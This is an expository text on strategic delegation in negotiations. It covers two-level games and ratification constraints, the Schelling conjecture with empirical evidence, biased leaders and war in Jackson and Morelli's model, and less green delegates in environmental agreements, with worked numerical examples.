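The chance to renegotiate can even help if it comes early enough. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts before the terms become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can use them to maximize their joint profit.

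These results show that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Polo and Tedeschi prove that visible contracts can support any outcome, even a wasteful one, that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. Models that predict a single outcome, such as the one with sales bonuses, do so by strictly limiting the contracts principals can write.

### Politicians, lawyers and civil servants

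An elected hawk is a stronger commitment than a hired one because voters usually cannot remove a politician during a negotiation, and millions of them would struggle to agree on new instructions. But a politician who wants to be re-elected may give way if voters start to want a deal. Voters also have to live with the politician's decisions on everything else, whereas a client can limit a lawyer to one case. The client can, however, tell the lawyer to settle, which weakens the commitment. A civil servant whose minister is easy to reach also has little power to commit anyone, unless the minister has publicly staked something on the instructions or cannot change them in time.

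| Condition | Elected politician | Hired lawyer | Civil servant under instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility: can the other side see what the delegate wants or must do? | Often: speeches and votes are public, though campaign promises may be insincere | Partly: the lawyer may have a known reputation, but fees and instructions are usually private | Rarely: instructions are usually confidential |
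| Permanence: is it hard for the principal to replace or re-instruct the delegate? | Usually, until the next election | Rarely: the client can usually accept an offer or change lawyers | Rarely: superiors can send new instructions at any time |
| Loyalty: will the delegate otherwise serve the principal? | Least reliably: the politician decides many other matters | Fairly well: the task is narrow, but the fee may distort the lawyer's advice | Fairly well: superiors can supervise the work, though not perfectly |

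## Tied hands: ratification at home and bargaining abroad

A negotiator who is willing to concede may be unable to, because other people have to approve the deal. In the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter wanted a treaty with Panama over control of the Panama Canal, but two-thirds of the US Senate had to approve it. Putnam (1988) recounts in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the terms. Carter also wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously endanger the treaty in the Senate.

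Putnam calls this kind of negotiation a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another. *Ratification* is the approval a deal needs at home to take effect. It may be a formal vote, but trade unions that can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate also have a say in ratifying it. People who ratify a deal can only accept or reject it, because any amendment would reopen the talks. They therefore compare it with having no deal, not with the deal they would like best.

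A country's *win-set* is the set of deals that would win ratification there. Two countries can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets, so a smaller win-set makes agreement less likely. But it may also get the country a better deal, because the other side has to offer more to reach an agreement.

### A smaller win-set on a line

Suppose countries A and B are dividing 100, and B's legislature will ratify any deal that leaves B at least 20, so A can get at most 80. A's legislature has nine members, and the smallest shares they would accept for A are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90. A's share has to be at least 40 if ratification takes five votes, and at least 70 if it takes eight.

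| Votes needed in A | Shares for A that both sides would ratify | A's share if negotiators settle halfway | A's share if negotiators would otherwise choose 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 40 to 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 of 9 | 50 to 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 8 of 9 | 70 to 80 | 75 | 70 |
| 9 of 9 | none | no deal | no deal |

In the third column, the negotiators settle halfway between the lowest and highest shares that both legislatures would ratify. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, use roughly this assumption to explain why a constraint helps. Under this assumption, each increase in the number of votes required for ratification improves A's deal, until a single member who insists on 90 can block any agreement.

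In the last column, both negotiators would accept any share themselves and would agree on 50. A's legislature then has the same effect as a delegate's orders in the earlier split of 100, changing the deal only if it would reject 50.

A moderate negotiator with tied hands therefore gains less often than a biased delegate, who wins more than 50 even with a floor of only 40. But tying a moderate's hands avoids the problem of loyalty, since she stays moderate in everything else she does.

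A negotiator can also be tougher than the legislature, in which case her own limit constrains the deal. Putnam's example is the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and Senate favoured ratifying it with reservations that Britain and France would have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

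### Promises that a negotiator cannot keep

Putnam distinguishes two ways a government can fail to honour a deal. In *voluntary defection*, it breaks its word because it expects to gain. In *involuntary defection*, it wants to keep its word but cannot get the deal ratified. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change.

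A government that expects to deal with the same partners again has good reason to avoid voluntary defection, but it still can't keep an agreement that it lacks the votes to ratify at home. Partners may also find it hard to tell whether a government lacked the votes or changed its mind, since it can blame its legislature in either case.

The risk of involuntary defection can cancel the advantage of a small win-set. Suppose B must give up an offer of 30 from another partner to sign with A. If A's legislature is certain to ratify, B will sign for a share of 30. If there is a one-in-four chance that the legislature will reject the deal and leave B with nothing, B will sign only for 40 or more, because a three-in-four chance of 40 is worth 30. A then has to concede at least 10 more than if ratification were certain.

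A negotiator needs to convince the other side that the proposed deal will be ratified at home but that a slightly less favourable one would not. Carter managed this before the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn beforehand and later discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came to believe that Carter could not end the controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

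### Does a constraint make a negotiator stronger?

Political scientists call the claim that constraints at home help a negotiator abroad the *Schelling conjecture*, after Schelling's argument that a bargainer can gain by being unable to concede. Whether it holds depends partly on who is uncertain about what. Clark and colleagues compare two models from the mid-1990s. Milner and Rosendorff assumed uncertainty between a country's negotiator and its ratifiers, and found that the conjecture holds only under quite limited conditions. Clark and Duchesne assumed that the foreign government does not know what the ratifiers would accept. The negotiator can then exaggerate the ratifiers' demands, and the conjecture holds under a wider range of conditions.

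Negotiators can plausibly bluff about what their legislators will ratify because they meet each other but not the legislators on the other side. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. But a government that knows it is poorly informed may also suspect a bluff and refuse to make concessions.

Most early models also constrain only one of the two sides, as König and Slapin (2004) note of Iida (1993) and Mo (1994) in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*. In reality, both sides are often constrained. During the canal talks, the Americans worried that delay would endanger Torrijos's position and that Panama would be impossible to deal with without him, so his weakness helped Panama in the bargaining, as the need for Senate approval helped Carter.

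Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) models negotiations in which both sides face domestic constraints. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen, and there is also an equilibrium in which the talks drag on and both sides do worse than they would without constraints. Incomplete information therefore makes the advantage of a high constraint much less dependable, though it does not always remove it.

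Many models also assume that ratifiers treat each deal as their last chance for one. A legislature that prefers any possible deal to none would then approve whatever it received and have no influence. In practice, rejection often leads to another round of talks, so even a legislature that badly wants a deal may hold out for a better one. In Mo's 1994 model, an early exception, a domestic group can reject a deal because it expects to make or receive other offers later. If the group is tough, the foreign government has less to gain from waiting, so it concedes more right away.

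Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, studies this possibility in a model where two negotiators take turns making offers. Suppose A and B are dividing a dollar, B makes the first offer, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. Without a ratifier, B offers A 47 cents. Now suppose A needs the approval of a ratifier who receives a tiny fraction of A's share and is more patient, valuing a dollar in the next round at 98 cents. B has to offer A 83 cents, because the ratifier would turn down anything less and wait. If the ratifier received nothing from the deal, she would have no reason to wait, and B would again offer 47 cents.

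A ratifier can also harm both negotiators. In another of Humphreys's examples, both negotiators are so impatient that each would rather accept the other's ideal deal than wait a round. One of them must satisfy a patient ratifier, and he does this by conceding to the ratifier on an issue that matters little to him but a great deal to her, the other negotiator. His satisfaction falls from 10 to 9.7, and hers from 9 to 8.3.

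### Which divisions at home help

A hawkish legislature helps its negotiator only if it is hawkish about the issues on which the two governments disagree. Suppose governments A and B disagree about tariffs but both want common safety standards. Humphreys's results imply that A's negotiator gains if A's legislature is more protectionist than she is, because B then has to concede more on tariffs. If the legislature objects to the safety standards instead, B can win the legislature's votes by agreeing to weaker standards. A's negotiator then gets weaker standards than she wanted and no concession on tariffs in return.

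The distance between the government's and the legislature's positions also matters. König and Slapin describe a later model by Milner and Rosendorff in which a legislature somewhat more hawkish than the government moves the deal towards what the government wants. If the legislature becomes even more hawkish, the deal moves past that point and closer to what the legislature wants. The country may then seem to have bargained well, even though its government would have preferred a softer deal.

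Division can also make agreement easier. In the canal talks, Americans who disagreed about the treaty mostly differed over how much to risk for better terms, so hawks made the win-set smaller. But sometimes people at home want different things. Putnam imagines a country choosing between deal X, deal Y and no deal:

- 45 per cent want X and would rather have no deal than Y;
- 45 per cent want Y and would rather have no deal than X;
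- 10 per cent prefer Y but would accept X.

If a country were divided so that deals X and Y would each get 55 per cent of the vote against no deal, either could pass. If instead 90 per cent wanted X and would rather have no deal than Y, only X could pass. The divided country can therefore sign a wider range of deals, but foreigners can also push it more easily towards the one they prefer.

Leaders sometimes welcome foreign pressure. Putnam concludes that at the Bonn summit a powerful minority in each of the main governments already wanted what foreigners were demanding. Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's national product but privately favoured it. Without the summit, it would have been hard, and perhaps impossible, for him to enact. A leader in this position uses foreign pressure to escape constraints at home and has no wish to exploit them.

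### Evidence on constraints that leaders inherit

Constitutions, party systems and strong trade unions usually exist before the talks begin, so foreigners find them more credible than constraints a leader has just created. Researchers can also compare governments that face more or fewer of these existing constraints.

The EU's 15 members negotiated the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997, and each had to ratify it under its own rules. According to König and Slapin, Hug and König (2002) found that governments constrained in more areas gained more from the treaty. König and Slapin extended the analysis to questions about EU institutions. For each policy area, they identified the party whose votes would decide ratification and used a survey of its voters to estimate its support for European integration. They counted a government as constrained in an area if this support fell below the midpoint of their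 scale. By this measure, Finland was constrained in five of six substantive policy areas.

König and Slapin then tested which models predicted the final treaty most closely. In some, an integrationist body bargains with a constrained government, while in simpler ones that body makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The table shows the smallest error for each type, measured as a distance on their map of positions.

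| Type of model | Error on substantive policy | Error on EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with the most constrained government | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it proposal | 1.24 | 1.01 |

Accounting for constraints at home improves predictions of substantive policy but not of institutions. The policy result is only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because König and Slapin assume that constrained governments are more patient, and more patient governments always get better deals in this kind of model.

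Denmark came closer than any other country to getting the treaty it wanted. Ratification there required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and everyone knew that Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty. This fits the conjecture, but Denmark's government may also have started close to the likely compromise.

Trade disputes provide a larger sample. Under a trade law called Section 301, the United States can threaten to retaliate against countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. Duchesne (1997), as reported by Clark and colleagues, statistically analyzed 75 such cases between 1975 and 1993 and found that the United States was less successful against countries whose governments faced more institutional constraints. It did worse against the European Community (the EU's forerunner), where several governments might be able to block a deal, than against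 Japan, where a government with a parliamentary majority faced no such veto.

But Europe could also retaliate more effectively. Duchesne divided the share of America's national product that came from exports to each partner by the share of the partner's that came from exports to America. The ratio was about 1 for the European Community, 0.25 for Japan and 0.08 for Canada. Europe's size may therefore explain some of the success that Clark and colleagues attribute to its institutions. Europe also didn't always do well. Clark and colleagues cite Odell's finding, in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam), that the United States got more from the European Community in a dispute over animal feed than from Brazil in one over computers.

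Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) test whether constraints help governments in a much weaker position. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and usually demands reforms in return. Caraway, Rickard and Anner (2012), in *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics*, searched the documents for its loan programmes from 1980 to 2000 for binding conditions that affect workers, such as wage freezes, privatisation and pension cuts. No programme had such conditions before 1987, but about a quarter did afterwards, with a peak of nearly 44 per cent in 1999.

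Among democratic borrowers, those with stronger labour movements received less intrusive conditions of this kind. Caraway and colleagues argue that governments use workers' opposition as a bargaining chip and that the IMF is more willing to give way when labour is powerful. Their study has the advantage of looking at specific conditions, since workers care more about their wages and pensions than about the total number of conditions on a loan.

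Evidence from the timing of elections supports the same conclusion. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* reports that the IMF set softer labour conditions on loans negotiated in the six months before a democratic election. Comparing loans by election timing is useful because a country's labour movement changes little in a few months, while the government's fear of angry voters may change a lot.

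Neither result shows that the governments themselves were moderate. A government that depends on workers' votes may bargain hard because it wants to protect them, not because its hands are tied. Some governments also want the opposite of what the conjecture assumes. According to Putnam, Italian conservatives used IMF pressure in 1974 and 1977 to push through policies they could not have enacted otherwise. Strong unions are an obstacle to the deal that such a government wants.

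### Constraints that leaders choose

Leaders who lack a useful constraint may try to create one. Reiter describes how states make their threats more credible by signing binding alliance treaties or deploying small contingents of troops. In trade or arms talks, a leader can promise voters a particular result, so that settling for less would be embarrassing.

Such promises are hard to undo. Putnam warns that a leader who rallies the public behind a demand may permanently change public attitudes and then be unable to get a compromise ratified. The other side can also respond by insisting that a negotiator secure room for manoeuvre at home before the talks start, or by appealing directly to the people who will ratify the deal. In 1977, the IMF's negotiator consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders and put more emphasis on long-term investment, without dropping the Fund's short-term demands.

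In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Leventoglu and Tarar (2005) show that public promises can leave both sides worse off. Suppose two leaders are dividing 100, and each can promise voters at least 70. A leader who breaks this promise by signing for less loses support worth 15. If neither makes the promise, they split the sum equally. If only one does, Nash's bargaining solution gives that leader 70 and the other 30. If both do, they still get 50 each, but each loses 15 for breaking the promise and ends up with 35.

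This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it gives leaders a reason to negotiate in secret. But a leader who has promised nothing in public has less protection against an opponent's demands.

The farm talks between the United States and the European Community from 1986 to 1993 show what can happen when one side changes its own constraints. Clark and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. In 1987, the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. The Community could offer only what its most reluctant members, led by France, would accept. This was too little for the Americans, and the talks failed in 1990 and again in 1991.
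2. In May 1992, the Community reformed its farm policy and gave its negotiators more freedom. That November they reached the Blair House agreement, which would cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 per cent over six years.
3. France denounced the agreement and demanded more control over the negotiators. In September 1993, the member governments decided to monitor the talks constantly and to approve the final result by consensus.
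4. The United States agreed to reopen parts of the deal and made concessions that benefited European farmers, especially French ones. The talks ended on 15 December 1993.

The Community's tight constraints first prevented any deal. Loosening them made a deal possible, and tightening them again improved the terms for the Community. This matches the table of win-sets, but the Americans faced a deadline as well as the French veto. The law that guaranteed a trade deal a single yes-or-no vote in Congress, without amendments, expired on the day the talks ended. This gave American negotiators their own reason to settle, so in their case a constraint at home may have weakened their bargaining position.

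## Choosing leaders more willing to go to war

When trade talks fail, both sides usually carry on under the old terms, but when talks over territory or resources fail, they may fight. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) study what happens when the person who decides whether to fight stands to gain more or lose less from a war than the country does.

In their model, a war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth. A leader's *political bias*, *B*, is the share of the spoils the leader would keep divided by the share of the country's wealth the leader owns. A leader who owns 1 per cent of the country's wealth but would keep 3 per cent of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader whose two shares are equal has a bias of 1 and is called unbiased. Bias can also represent motives other than money. A leader who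 wants glory has a bias above 1, and one who fears losing office after a defeat has a bias below 1.

Suppose a country has wealth *w*, its enemy has wealth *v*, and the country would win a war with probability *p*. Its leader wants to fight if

*B* × *pGv* > [*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*]*w*.

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the expected loss, made up of the cost of fighting and the wealth the enemy would take if it won.

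Two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other for a binding promise to keep the peace. Suppose a country with wealth of 10 faces one with wealth of 100, and each has an even chance of winning. War costs each country a tenth of its wealth (*C* = 0.1), and the loser gives the winner a fifth of its wealth (*G* = 0.2). The poor country expects spoils of 10 and losses of 2, for an expected gain of 8 from attacking. The rich country expects to lose 19. Both are better off than in a war if the rich country pays the poor one between 8 and 19. The difference of 11 is the wealth that fighting would destroy.

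Jackson and Morelli offer this as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that checks and balances make democratic leaders less biased. Two democracies could still go to war if their leaders were biased enough.

### What a biased leader can extract

If payments are impossible, a leader's only decision is whether to fight. Citizens then want a leader who would decide as they would, in line with the ally principle. If payments are possible, citizens have a reason to choose someone keener to fight than they are, because such a leader can demand payment for staying at peace.

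In Jackson and Morelli's main example, two countries, here called North and South, each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4, so each country expects spoils of 20 and losses of 30. A leader with bias *B* values the war at 20*B* − 30, so she wants war only if *B* is above 1.5. She values a payment of *t* to her country at *Bt*, so she will keep the peace for a payment of 20 − 30/*B*, which is 5 if her bias is 2 and 10 if it is 3. An unbiased leader on the other side expects a war to cost her country 10 and will pay up to that amount to avoid it. If *B* is above 3, the biased leader demands more than 10 and the countries fight.

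The table shows each country's expected wealth, with North's first.

| | South's leader has a bias of 1 | South's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| North's leader has a bias of 1 | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| North's leader has a bias of 3 | 110, 90 | 90, 90 |

If both leaders are unbiased, either country can gain 10 by switching to a hawk. Jackson and Morelli expect one country to do so and the other to choose an unbiased leader and pay. But if North's leader has a bias of exactly 3, South gets 90 whether it pays or fights, so it has no reason to prefer an unbiased leader to a hawk. If the bias were 2.9, South could keep the peace by paying about 9.7, which would be slightly better for it than fighting.

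When countries can choose any bias, many pairs of leaders are in equilibrium. South can limit what it pays by choosing a mildly hawkish leader. A leader with a bias of 1.25 thinks war would cost only 5 and will pay no more than that, so North then does best with a bias of 2. If both leaders have a bias of 1.5, neither pays anything. Jackson and Morelli prove that in every equilibrium without war, at least one leader has a bias above 1 and neither has a bias below 1. As in the split of 100, whichever country commits first can pick the outcome it likes best. If North commits first, it picks a leader with a bias of 3.

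In other equilibria, the countries fight. Each chooses an extreme hawk because it expects the other to choose one so extreme that no acceptable payment could prevent a war. Jackson and Morelli consider these equilibria less plausible because a country gains nothing by choosing an extreme hawk when the other side does too, and the choice could cost it a large payment if the other side's leader turned out to be less hawkish.

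### How a sensible choice can end in war

A country may also end up at war because it chooses its leader before it knows what the leader will face. In Jackson and Morelli's second example, North chooses its leader first, when neither country knows whether the winner of a war would take 0.4 or 0.6 of the loser's wealth. South sees North's choice and then, still not knowing, chooses a leader whose bias is no more than 1.

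| | Winner would take 0.4 | Winner would take 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| North's leader has a bias of 2 | South pays 5 | South pays 10 |
| North's leader has a bias of 3 | South pays 10 | War |

When the spoils are larger, a leader with a bias of 3 demands 16.7 to keep the peace. South refuses because it would still lose only 10 on average in a war, since it could win the larger spoils as well as lose them.

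North's choice depends on the probability *q* that the spoils are small. A bias of 3 gives North 90 + 20*q* on average, and a bias of 2 gives it 110 − 5*q*. North prefers the more biased leader if *q* is above 0.8. If *q* is 0.9, it expects 108 instead of 105.5, but accepts a one-in-ten chance of war to get it. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause wars, because they give countries a reason to choose biased leaders.

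Long-serving leaders add another danger. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a leader who bargains repeatedly. They find that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay. When power is uneven, a country may select a leader who eventually takes it to war. They suggest that especially weak rebel groups might choose aggressive leaders for the same reason.

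### Payments, promises and bribes

The argument for choosing a hawkish leader holds only if payments can buy peace. Jackson and Morelli admit that direct evidence of such payments is hard to find, because historians have mostly studied the wars that happened. They count concessions of territory as payments, and cite Israel's 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, which followed the principle of "land for peace". Their example of a payment that failed is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Hitler accepted territory but did not then keep the peace.

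Without binding promises, even unbiased leaders may fight. Suppose the rich country in the earlier example pays the poor one 19, the most it is willing to pay. The rich country now has 81 and the poor one 29. The poor country expects spoils of 8.1 from a war and losses of 5.8, so it still wants to attack. The rich country would have to pay almost 27 to prevent an attack, which is more than a war would cost it. A larger payment can even be worse than a smaller one. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 does not, because the extra wealth shifts too much military power to the recipient.

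A biased leader may also be disloyal. If a ruler owns 20 per cent of the country's wealth and has a bias of 3, he keeps 60 per cent of any payment, so when South pays 10, everyone else in North shares only 4. South might also bribe the leader directly. A leader who owns 1 per cent of North's wealth and keeps 3 per cent of its gains would receive 0.3 from a payment of 10, so a private bribe of 0.3 would satisfy him just as well. Jackson and Morelli leave such bribes out of their model but note that they could have more effect than payments to the country.

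Jackson and Morelli also assume that each side knows the other leader's bias and that citizens can choose it. But a candidate who knows that hawks extract more from the other side has a reason to pose as one. Citizens also did not choose many of the leaders who stand to gain most from war, because those leaders are autocrats. In these cases, the model shows which leader would serve the citizens best but does not explain how the actual leader came to power.

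### Changing a leader's incentives after the election

Citizens who cannot choose a leader's bias may still be able to adjust it by deciding when to dismiss her. *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2019) models a leader who bears only part of the cost of war and knows more than the foreign government about her chances of winning. She can start a crisis by demanding more of a disputed territory, and the foreign government then makes an offer or goes to war.

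Suppose a leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole of a disputed territory if she goes to war. War would cost the citizens the equivalent of 20 per cent of the territory, but she feels only half of that cost. The citizens would therefore settle for 40 per cent of the territory, while she would hold out for 50. Suppose also that she values staying in office as much as the whole territory. If voters make her re-election 10 percentage points less likely after a war than after a settlement, she will accept 40 per cent, as they would. If they make it 10 points less likely after a settlement than after a war, she will hold out for 60.

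Voters may want to discourage war, which corrects the leader's bias, or to discourage settlement, which exaggerates that bias and may lead the foreign government to offer more. Ashworth and Ramsay find that the better policy depends on the costs of war and on how much territory the country already has. In both cases, voters do best to punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down, relative to leaders who never start one.

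Instead of electing a hawk, voters can threaten to dismiss a leader over how she handles a crisis. This has the advantage that they can use the threat on a leader they chose for other reasons. But Ashworth and Ramsay assume that voters follow a rule fixed in advance. Once a crisis is over, voters may have no reason to dismiss a leader whose settlement they like, and a foreign government that expects them to keep her will not believe the threat.

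### When hawks accept worse deals than doves

Leaders who want to be re-elected may waste a hawk's bargaining advantage. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that offers to cooperate with a country in return for concessions. The country's leader accepts or refuses, voters then choose between a hawk and a dove, and the winner can negotiate again.

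In the simplest version, the country can concede nothing, a third or two-thirds of what the foreign power wants. The dove would concede two-thirds rather than have no agreement, but the hawk would concede at most a third. The foreign power would rather cooperate for no concession than not cooperate. So a hawk who inherits a deal that concedes two-thirds can credibly threaten to leave it, and the foreign power will give up the whole concession to keep her in. A dove can't credibly make the same threat, because everyone knows he prefers the deal to no deal.

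| Agreement before the election | Concession if the dove wins | Concession if the hawk wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two-thirds | One-third |
| Concede one-third | One-third | One-third |
| Concede two-thirds | Two-thirds | None |

Voters who look ahead compare the last two columns. They have a reason to prefer the hawk if there is no agreement or a bad one, but not if the country has already conceded a third. A hawk in office who cares enough about re-election will therefore refuse the moderate deal, although she likes it. She will either put off the talks until after the election or sign the bad deal and plan to reopen it. Melnick and Smith think she is more likely to delay than to sign a deal she dislikes. A dove in office wants the moderate deal because it removes his opponent's advantage, so he may end up with better terms than the hawk would.

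Voters who judge an incumbent on past performance consider whether the deal is better than no deal. If they are hawkish, a dovish leader can't make large concessions and keep his job, much as a hawkish legislature would constrain him under the Schelling conjecture. If they are dovish, a hawkish leader may concede more than she would like because they will reward her for reaching an agreement.

Melnick and Smith illustrate the model with the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Donald Trump campaigned against it in 2016, and his willingness to leave gave him more leverage to demand better terms. But the United States withdrew in May 2018 without getting them. In 2021, Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a more hawkish president who demanded more relief from sanctions. Under Jackson and Morelli's model, one would expect a more accommodating president, since a hawk on one side makes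 such a leader more useful to the other. Melnick and Smith argue that the American withdrawal strengthened Iran's hardliners at the polls.

### Hawks who make peace

Voters may also value a hawk for his ability to make peace. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because Americans trusted a president with his anti-communist record not to concede too much. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with survey experiments about leaders who seek better relations with a foreign enemy. Hawks faced less opposition at home than doves. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who made a peaceful gesture as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage even when the effort failed.

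Foreigners seem to react differently. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022), American adults read about a future Russian president, with a reputation as either a hawk or a dove, who closes some of his country's military bases in the Arctic. They then said whether the United States should close bases in return. When American forces in the region were stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30 per cent favoured closing American bases if the president was a hawk, and about 46 per cent if he was a dove. Respondents were also much more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When Russia had the stronger forces and kept its lead after closing a base, few respondents wanted to close American bases, whether the president was a hawk or a dove.

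A hawk's advantage at home makes it harder to tell why voters elected him. In Jackson and Morelli's model, citizens want a hawk only because foreigners will concede more to avoid a war with him. Voters who trust a hawk to judge whether a peace deal is safe would want him even if foreigners treated every leader alike, so their choice would not be strategic. However, the experiments measured approval of leaders already in office and do not show that people vote for hawks because of this trust.

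### Do private stakes affect decisions about war?

The best evidence that personal gains and losses influence decisions about war comes from votes on conscription in the US Congress. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) compared legislators who had sons of draft age with those who had daughters of that age. The sex of a child is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. Legislators with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had average support of 58 per cent. The main analysis covers 140 votes between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

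Legislators with draft-age sons seem to have been less willing to support conscription because they wanted to protect their own families, not because they had become more dovish in general. McGuirk and colleagues found that the average legislator was 12.7 percentage points more likely to support conscription a year after his youngest son became too old for the draft than a year before. If having a son in danger had taught legislators more about the costs of war to everyone, they should have remembered the lesson after the danger passed. Legislators with draft-age sons were also no less likely to side with well-known hawks on measures unrelated to the draft.

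This supports Jackson and Morelli's premise that leaders who escape the costs of war are more willing to impose them on others. It is less direct evidence about the decision to start a war, since most votes on conscription concern how to raise an army. McGuirk and colleagues also cite research on European monarchs, including Benzell and Cooke's finding that family ties between rulers contributed to a decline in wars. Monarchs decided whether to fight, but their subjects had not chosen them.

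This evidence does not show that voters choose biased leaders to gain leverage abroad. The comparison of legislators with sons and legislators with daughters relies on a difference that voters did not choose. Voters did react to that difference, however. During the First World War, when conscription was relatively popular, legislators with sons of draft age were significantly less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, when conscription had become much less popular, this disadvantage had disappeared. Voters may have wanted representatives who supported the draft because they agreed with it, regardless of how they expected foreign governments to respond.

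## Choosing less green negotiators for environmental agreements

A leader who cares little about pollution can extract payments from other countries by being willing to let it continue, just as a hawkish leader can by being willing to fight. Suppose two countries share a dirty sea, and each benefits from whatever the other cleans up. If voters in one country send a negotiator who cares about the sea as much as they do, the other country knows that their country will do much of the cleaning even without a deal. If they send someone who cares less, the other country has to offer more to get a deal.

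A clean sea is a *public good*, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. In Segendorff's model of such a good, delegation could leave both nations worse off than if they had not negotiated. Environmental economists have asked how general this problem is, and whether voters would choose the same kind of politician if there were no agreement to negotiate.

### A worked example

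*The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2020) models two countries that bargain over pollution and can pay each other. The following illustration is a simple case of that model.

Countries A and B can each cut pollution, which economists call *abatement*. Voters in both countries value each unit of abatement at 1, wherever it takes place. A country that abates *q* units pays a cost of *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each country sends a delegate, whose weight is the value they place on a unit of abatement. A faithful delegate has a weight of 1, and a less green one has a lower weight. The delegates have equal bargaining power, and if talks fail, each decides how much their own country abates.

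Without an agreement, faithful delegates abate 1 unit each. Each country gains 2 from the combined abatement and pays 0.5 for its own, for a net gain of 1.5. With an agreement, the delegates also count the benefit to the other country, so each country abates 2 units. Each then gains 4 and pays 2, for a net gain of 2.

Now suppose A sends a delegate with a weight of 0.4, while B's delegate is faithful:

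1. If talks failed, A would abate 0.4 units and B would abate 1. A's delegate values this outcome at 0.48, and B's values it at 0.90.
2. The deal that is best for the two delegates combined has each country abate 1.4 units, at a cost of 0.98 each.
3. A's delegate values this deal at only 0.14, so would rather let the talks fail. B's delegate values it at 1.82.
4. B therefore pays A 0.63, which leaves each delegate 0.29 better off than without a deal.

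A's voters value the abatement in full, so they get 2.45. B's voters get 1.19, less than the 1.5 they would have had with no talks and faithful politicians in both countries. B's delegate still signs because A's delegate is already in place and B would get only 0.90 without a deal.

| Delegates' weights (A, B) | Total abatement | Payment from B to A | A's voters get | B's voters get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
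| 1 and 1, no agreement | 2 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 and 1 | 2.8 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 1.19 |
| 4/7 and 4/7 | 2.29 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

B's voters can respond by sending a less green delegate too. In equilibrium, both delegates have a weight of 4/7, neither country pays the other, and each gets 1.63. The two countries lose almost three-quarters of what they could have gained from cooperating.

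The agreement creates this distortion. Without bargaining, B's delegate abates 1 unit whatever A does. If A's voters chose a delegate with a weight of 0.4, they would get 1.32 instead of 1.5, so they choose one who shares their preferences.

As in Segendorff's model, the damage is smaller if the voters themselves decide what happens when talks fail. In the example, both countries would then send delegates with a weight of 3/4, and each would get about 1.88.

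### Pollution that harms everyone equally

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that in the extreme case of "global" pollution, which harms both countries equally wherever it comes from, the elected politicians pay no attention to the environment and the agreement is totally ineffective. If governments cannot negotiate and voters know this, the elected politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off than with bargaining.

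Pollution is global in the worked example too, yet voters there choose delegates with a weight of 4/7 instead of zero. Arvaniti and Habla trace the difference to the cost of abatement. Buchholz and colleagues assume that each unit costs the same as the last, so politicians who give the environment no weight have no reason to limit pollution, and emissions grow without bound. When each unit costs more than the last, the first units are cheap and voters lose more by forgoing them. Arvaniti and Habla prove that delegates in their model are still always less green than the voters who choose them, but that an agreement always reduces total emissions compared with no agreement.

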